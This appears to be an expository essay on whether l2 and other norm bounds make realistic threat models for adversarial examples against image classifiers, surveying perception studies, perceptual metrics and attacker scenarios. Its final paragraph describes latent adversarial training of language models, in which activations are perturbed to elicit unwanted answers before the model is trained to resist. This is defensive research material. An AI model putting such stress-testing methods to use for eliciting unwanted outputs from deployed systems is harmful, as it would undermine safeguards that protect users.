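An l2 bound is a realistic threat model only if people see no important difference between images a short l2 distance apart and attackers have to stay within that distance. Either condition could hold without the other. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that even a norm that matched human vision perfectly would matter little for security, because they could find no real attacker who must make an undetectable change to a given image.

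### What each norm limits

The argument for the l-infinity norm is that it prevents an attacker from adding a bright dot or a dark line, since a bound of 8/255 limits the change in each colour value to about 3% of its range. The bound still allows a faint pattern over the whole image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack in which a change of 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

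The l2 norm limits the total change instead. Divided by √d, it equals the root-mean-square error, a traditional measure of damage to compressed or transmitted images. Engineers usually convert this error to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With colour values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( √d / ‖δ‖₂ )

and a higher figure means a smaller error. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 gives 20 · log₁₀(55.4/0.5) = 40.9 decibels. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the figure is 30.1 decibels, which corresponds to twelve times the squared error. Lossy image compression typically gives between 30 and 50 decibels.

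| Perturbation | l2 norm | Root-mean-square change | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10, every value changed by 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, l2 budget of 3 | 3 | 2.0/255 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, every value changed by 4/255 | 6.09 | 4/255 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, l2 norm of 30, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment | 30 | 20/255 | 22.2 |

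By this measure, the l2 budgets look safer than the l-infinity ones, but PSNR is based on an average over the whole image, so it can stay high when a single pixel changes a lot. An attacker who uses the whole CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 on one pixel can change its red, green and blue values by 74/255 each. That makes a visible dot on a plain background, but the PSNR is still 40.9 decibels.

### Why squared error is a poor guide to appearance

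Squared error depends only on how much each value changes, so rearranging the entries of δ or reversing their signs doesn't affect it, but can greatly change how the image looks. If every value rises by 8/255, the picture is slightly brighter. If the signs of the changes are random, it looks grainy, and if they follow the outlines of letters, a viewer may be able to read a word. Noise that is invisible in grass can also be obvious in a clear sky. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik in which several images are the same l2 distance from a reference photograph, but some resemble it far more than others.

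Squared error can also be large when people see almost no change. If a 32 by 32 image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel switches the colour of one column. This changes 96 values by 1 each (32 pixels in three colour channels). The l2 norm is 9.8, about 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, define these two failures in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Closeness in a norm is necessary for perceptual similarity if every similar-looking image lies within the bound, and sufficient if every image within the bound looks similar. They use two CIFAR-10 images, which earlier researchers had rotated and shifted slightly, to show that closeness is not necessary. The altered images still look like the originals, but their l2 distances from the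 originals are at least 15.8, out of a maximum of 55.4. This corresponds to a PSNR of at most 10.9 decibels, far lower than that of any perturbation in the table.

### Tests with human viewers

To test whether closeness is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 299 participants, one study each for l2, l-infinity and l0, which counts the changed pixels. They had separate groups classify different versions of the same images, because asking people how similar two images are would have been ambiguous. One group saw ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Another saw adversarial examples that fooled the networks of Mądry and colleagues but were not meant to mislead people. The last group saw images that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the networks, within a similarly small distance of the originals. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25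 images.

In the l0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Sharif and colleagues conclude that the thresholds common in earlier work do not guarantee similarity in any of the three norms, but add that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible. An ordinary attack is designed to fool a network, not to find the changes within the ball that people would notice most. The problem is more serious for a defender, who trains the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, including at images that people would label differently.

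Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when people first notice a change to an image, which usually happens well before they would classify the image differently. The study used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten kinds of change to each. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when the image looked just noticeably different. The analysis included the 42 of 68 recruits who passed every attention check. If an l_p norm matched perception, the just-noticeable changes to a given photograph would all have about the same norm.

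For the macaw, the median l2 norm was 4.1 for a change in the direction of a PGD perturbation, but 17.3 for a change that moved every colour value by the same amount towards the middle of its range. These are root-mean-square changes of about 2 and 8.5 steps out of 255. The usual l2 budget for ImageNet also allows about 2 steps per value, so someone comparing two versions of this photograph might just notice a perturbation of that size.

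Another comparison rules out every l_p norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. Sen and colleagues changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. If each value changes by the same amount in both versions, the two perturbations have the same norm for every p, because no l_p norm depends on which pixels change. But people noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 steps and the change around the eyes at a median of 37.

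Of all the measures tested, the l3 norm, taken relative to the norm of the original photograph, varied least across the just-noticeable images. It was still a poor fit, as were structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, and distances between a network's activations. The study used only three photographs, so it cannot establish that l3 is generally better than l2. Participants could also return to the original for comparison, but the person an attacker needs to deceive often has no original.

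People are much less sensitive when they only have to judge whether an image looks real. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested attacks that change an image's colours or textures without a norm limit. In the study, 598 online workers saw pairs of an original image and an altered version and picked the one that looked realistic. They picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

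### A learned measure of perceptual distance

If distance between colour values does not match perception, distance between a network's activations might. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a classifier, normalizes the activations at several layers and joins them into one long vector φ. The distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

which is still an l2 distance, though between activations instead of colour values. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it to define a threat model that should include every imperceptible change, whatever its norm.

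Laidlaw and colleagues first checked LPIPS distance against human judgments. Online participants saw an ImageNet photograph and an adversarial version of it for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS distance matched people's answers better than the l2 distance between colour values did. These correlations compare averages for each attack and strength, so they do not measure how well LPIPS predicts what people notice in a single pair.

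The study also gives some support for choosing l2 among simple threat models. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each attack on a classifier adversarially trained against that same attack. At a given level of visibility, l2 attacks succeeded more often than l-infinity attacks, JPEG attacks (which alter an image's frequency components), small spatial distortions or recolouring.

They then trained classifiers against perturbations within an LPIPS budget and tested them on attacks they had not used in training. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet-100 in percent, at attack strengths that people found about equally visible. The column "All five" gives the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

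| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The LPIPS-trained network did slightly worse than the l2-trained one against l2, l-infinity and JPEG attacks. It did better against spatial distortions and recolouring, which can have large norms and still be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS-trained network kept 27.8% accuracy against all the simple attacks together, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the strongest of those attacks for each image. But its clean accuracy was much lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

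This is good evidence that a perceptual bound can improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but it does not solve the problem of imperceptible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches directly within the LPIPS bound, reduced the most robust ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. The measure can also fail because it is a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that imperceptible perturbations often change which of two images such a measure scores as closer to a reference, while people's judgment stays the same.

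### Changes that alter the true class

Tramèr and colleagues study invariance adversarial examples, in which a perturbation within the budget changes the class that people see but not the classifier's output. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A classifier trained to give the same output throughout the ball will make this error whenever the ball contains an image of another class.

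Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits by finding the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it as far as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

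They tried the images on a network certified at the second of these budgets, an l-infinity radius of 0.4. The certificate proves that for at least 87% of test images, the network gives the original label to every image within that radius. On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made ones, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when an attacker has turned one digit into another.

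An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically generated examples that changed people's answers within an l-infinity budget of 0.4, while five robust networks did so on 8% to 27%. Training at smaller budgets, below 0.1, also made networks disagree with people more often. Robust training has this effect because MNIST contains patterns that are too robust. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 and still does so when every pixel changes by 0.4, but it does not make a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, though not to the level of the undefended network.

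Tramèr and colleagues did not run an l2 version of this attack, but they tested a network trained with an l2 budget of 2 on the l0 examples. Its labels matched people's 27% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended network. Those examples exceed its l2 budget, so the results do not contradict any claim made for it, but they suggest that l2 training also makes a network insensitive to changes that matter.

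An image of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird illustrates the problem for photographs. The l2 norm of the change is 19, and random noise of the same norm is imperceptible, so no l2 budget can allow the noise and exclude the replacement. At the usual ImageNet budget of 3, the danger of changing what the image shows is limited to very small or faint objects. If an object differs from its background by 0.3 in every colour value, this budget can erase about 33 pixels, a square less than 6 pixels wide.

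They also prove that a distance measure with no such conflicts would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the true classes if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a distance, one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. This definition is stricter than a threat model requires, because a useful bound only has to exclude changes of class and need not include every image of the same class. A small enough l2 ball can still be safe, though it leaves out many harmless changes.

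### A threat measure that depends on direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that penalizes a perturbation for moving the image towards other classes. They choose 50 representative training images from every class other than the image's own. For an image x, the threat of a perturbation δ is

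max over these images x̃ of [ max( δ · (x̃ − x), 0 ) / ( ½ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂² ) ]

The threat is at least 1 if δ moves the image halfway to x̃, and at least 2 if δ moves it all the way. A perturbation perpendicular to every x̃ − x has zero threat, however long it is. The measure needs no pretrained network. For any threshold, the allowed perturbations form a convex region with flat sides, so standard attacks can project onto it, much as PGD does with a norm ball.

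In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an l-infinity norm of 240/255. Their threat is 0.38 for greater colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that changes the picture's class. The ranking is sensible, though a threshold of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur.

In a broader test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, compression and snow, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They compared the average threats of these corruptions with those of replacing a photograph with one from a different class. Their measure separated most of the harmless corruptions from the replacements, as did DreamSim, a neural measure fine-tuned on human judgments, but the l-infinity norm did not.

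The formula works less well when a change replaces a small object than when it replaces the whole photograph, because it measures movement towards another complete photograph, while the true class can depend on a small part of the image. The threat is at most 2‖δ‖₂/‖x̃ − x‖₂, where x̃ is the nearest of the representative images. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of norm 19. At the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, its threat would be at most 0.29, lower than that of the harmless change in saturation.

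Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet classifiers with perturbations that had to satisfy both the new limit and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Accuracy rose for every classifier compared with the l-infinity budget alone, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the worst. Adding a second limit can never reduce true robust accuracy, whichever changes it removes, so the rise alone does not confirm their suggestion that the new limit removes unsafe changes.

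The threshold makes their interpretation even less likely. As defined in the paper, the test uses 16/255 as the threshold for the new measure too, so a perturbation can't move the image more than 3.1% of the way towards any representative. Most of the changes this excludes must be safe. The attacks were also ordinary l-infinity attacks projected into the smaller region, and attacks designed for that region might lower the accuracies.

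### What attackers can do to an image

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by which inputs they are free to submit, and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
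| Any input that looks real to a person | Entering a guarded area despite a face-recognition ban |
| Any input with the required content | Sending spam, or posting banned pictures on social media |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed and will accept cropping or a wide border, so the attacker can make changes far outside any usual l2 ball. The spammer has no given image to perturb and can design one from scratch. The people banned from the guarded area only need a disguise that looks normal to guards who have never seen their faces. A less noticeable change may help some attackers avoid detection for longer, but they can still use a more visible one if the subtle one fails.

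Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes less skill and works in any light. Designers already have to make cars safe when a sign is missing, since signs blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the photograph than with an adversarial licence plate, because a misread plate leads to a human check.

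They tested this argument on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstands l-infinity perturbations up to 0.3. An attack that changed only background pixels, leaving the digit clear, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing randomly placed lines across the image typically produced an error after six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need a perturbation. The "test set attack" submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Training against l2 perturbations can make this attack easier, because it can raise the error rate on ordinary images. Among Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinary one had an error rate of 4.7% and the l2-trained one 9.2%, so this attacker would need about 21 attempts on average against the ordinary network and 11 against the l2-trained one.

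Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios in their 2018 survey are sketches rather than full studies of particular systems, and that a realistic case for undetectable changes may emerge. Their main point holds even if their list of scenarios is incomplete, because we can still ask anyone who claims that an l2 bound describes a real attacker to name the system and explain why the attacker must obey the bound.

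### The norm ball as a minimum test

One reply is that the test can be useful even if the l2 attacker is unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An image very close to a labelled photograph should have the same label, so nobody has to label the new images inside a small norm ball. No comparably easy way of labelling exists for most of image space. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that the topic is popular largely because of this convenience, since one short equation defines the problem and solving it requires no knowledge of any application.

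A classifier that fails the l2 test is not safe from an attacker who may make any content-preserving change to an uploaded file, because that attacker can also make small l2 perturbations. This reasoning applies only if the attacker controls individual colour values. Someone who alters a physical object lacks that control, because the camera angle and lighting also affect the image.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues' l2-trained network kept 41.0% accuracy against l2 attacks but only 12.3% against all five attacks together. Gilmer and colleagues object that the best solutions to the toy problem mostly train on the norm itself and have not carried over to other kinds of attack. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, however, l2 training did improve robustness to JPEG and spatial attacks, though not enough to make the network secure.

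Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the critique, disagreed with part of it in a separate passage. The other authors treat any increase in test error as a loss of security. Goodfellow argues that errors differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. Ilyas and colleagues' figures give an example. Their l2-trained network lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 70.9 points under l2 attacks of 0.5. If a share q of inputs comes from such attackers, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

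70.9 · q > 4.5 · (1 − q)

which means when q is above about 6%. The calculation is useful only if the attackers really use l2 perturbations of that size. If they submit ordinary images until one fails, the less accurate network is worse at any q.

The critique does not apply to l2 perturbations used as a research tool. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt work without a security motive, and Goodfellow adds that small-norm research can reveal basic weaknesses of deep networks. Neither the shifted-label experiment nor Gaziv and colleagues' tests on people depended on whether a real attacker would use such perturbations.

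Latent adversarial training of language models applies an l2 bound to perturbations that nobody sees. The trainer runs a prompt through the model up to some layer, takes the activations h there, and searches for a δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that makes the rest of the model produce an unwanted answer from h + δ. The trainer then updates the weights so that the model gives the wanted answer despite δ. Gradient steps work on activations as they do on colour values, because both are continuous, whereas a prompt consists of discrete tokens. A user who can only send prompts cannot add δ to the activations directly, so the bound sets the difficulty of the training problem instead of describing an attacker, and researchers have to test the trained model with real prompts. They also have to choose ε in proportion to the typical size of the activations, because the same ε can be a large change in one model and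 a small one in another. In a simple network with ReLU activations, for example, one can double a layer's activations and halve the weights applied to them without changing any output, and the same ε then allows only half as large a relative change.
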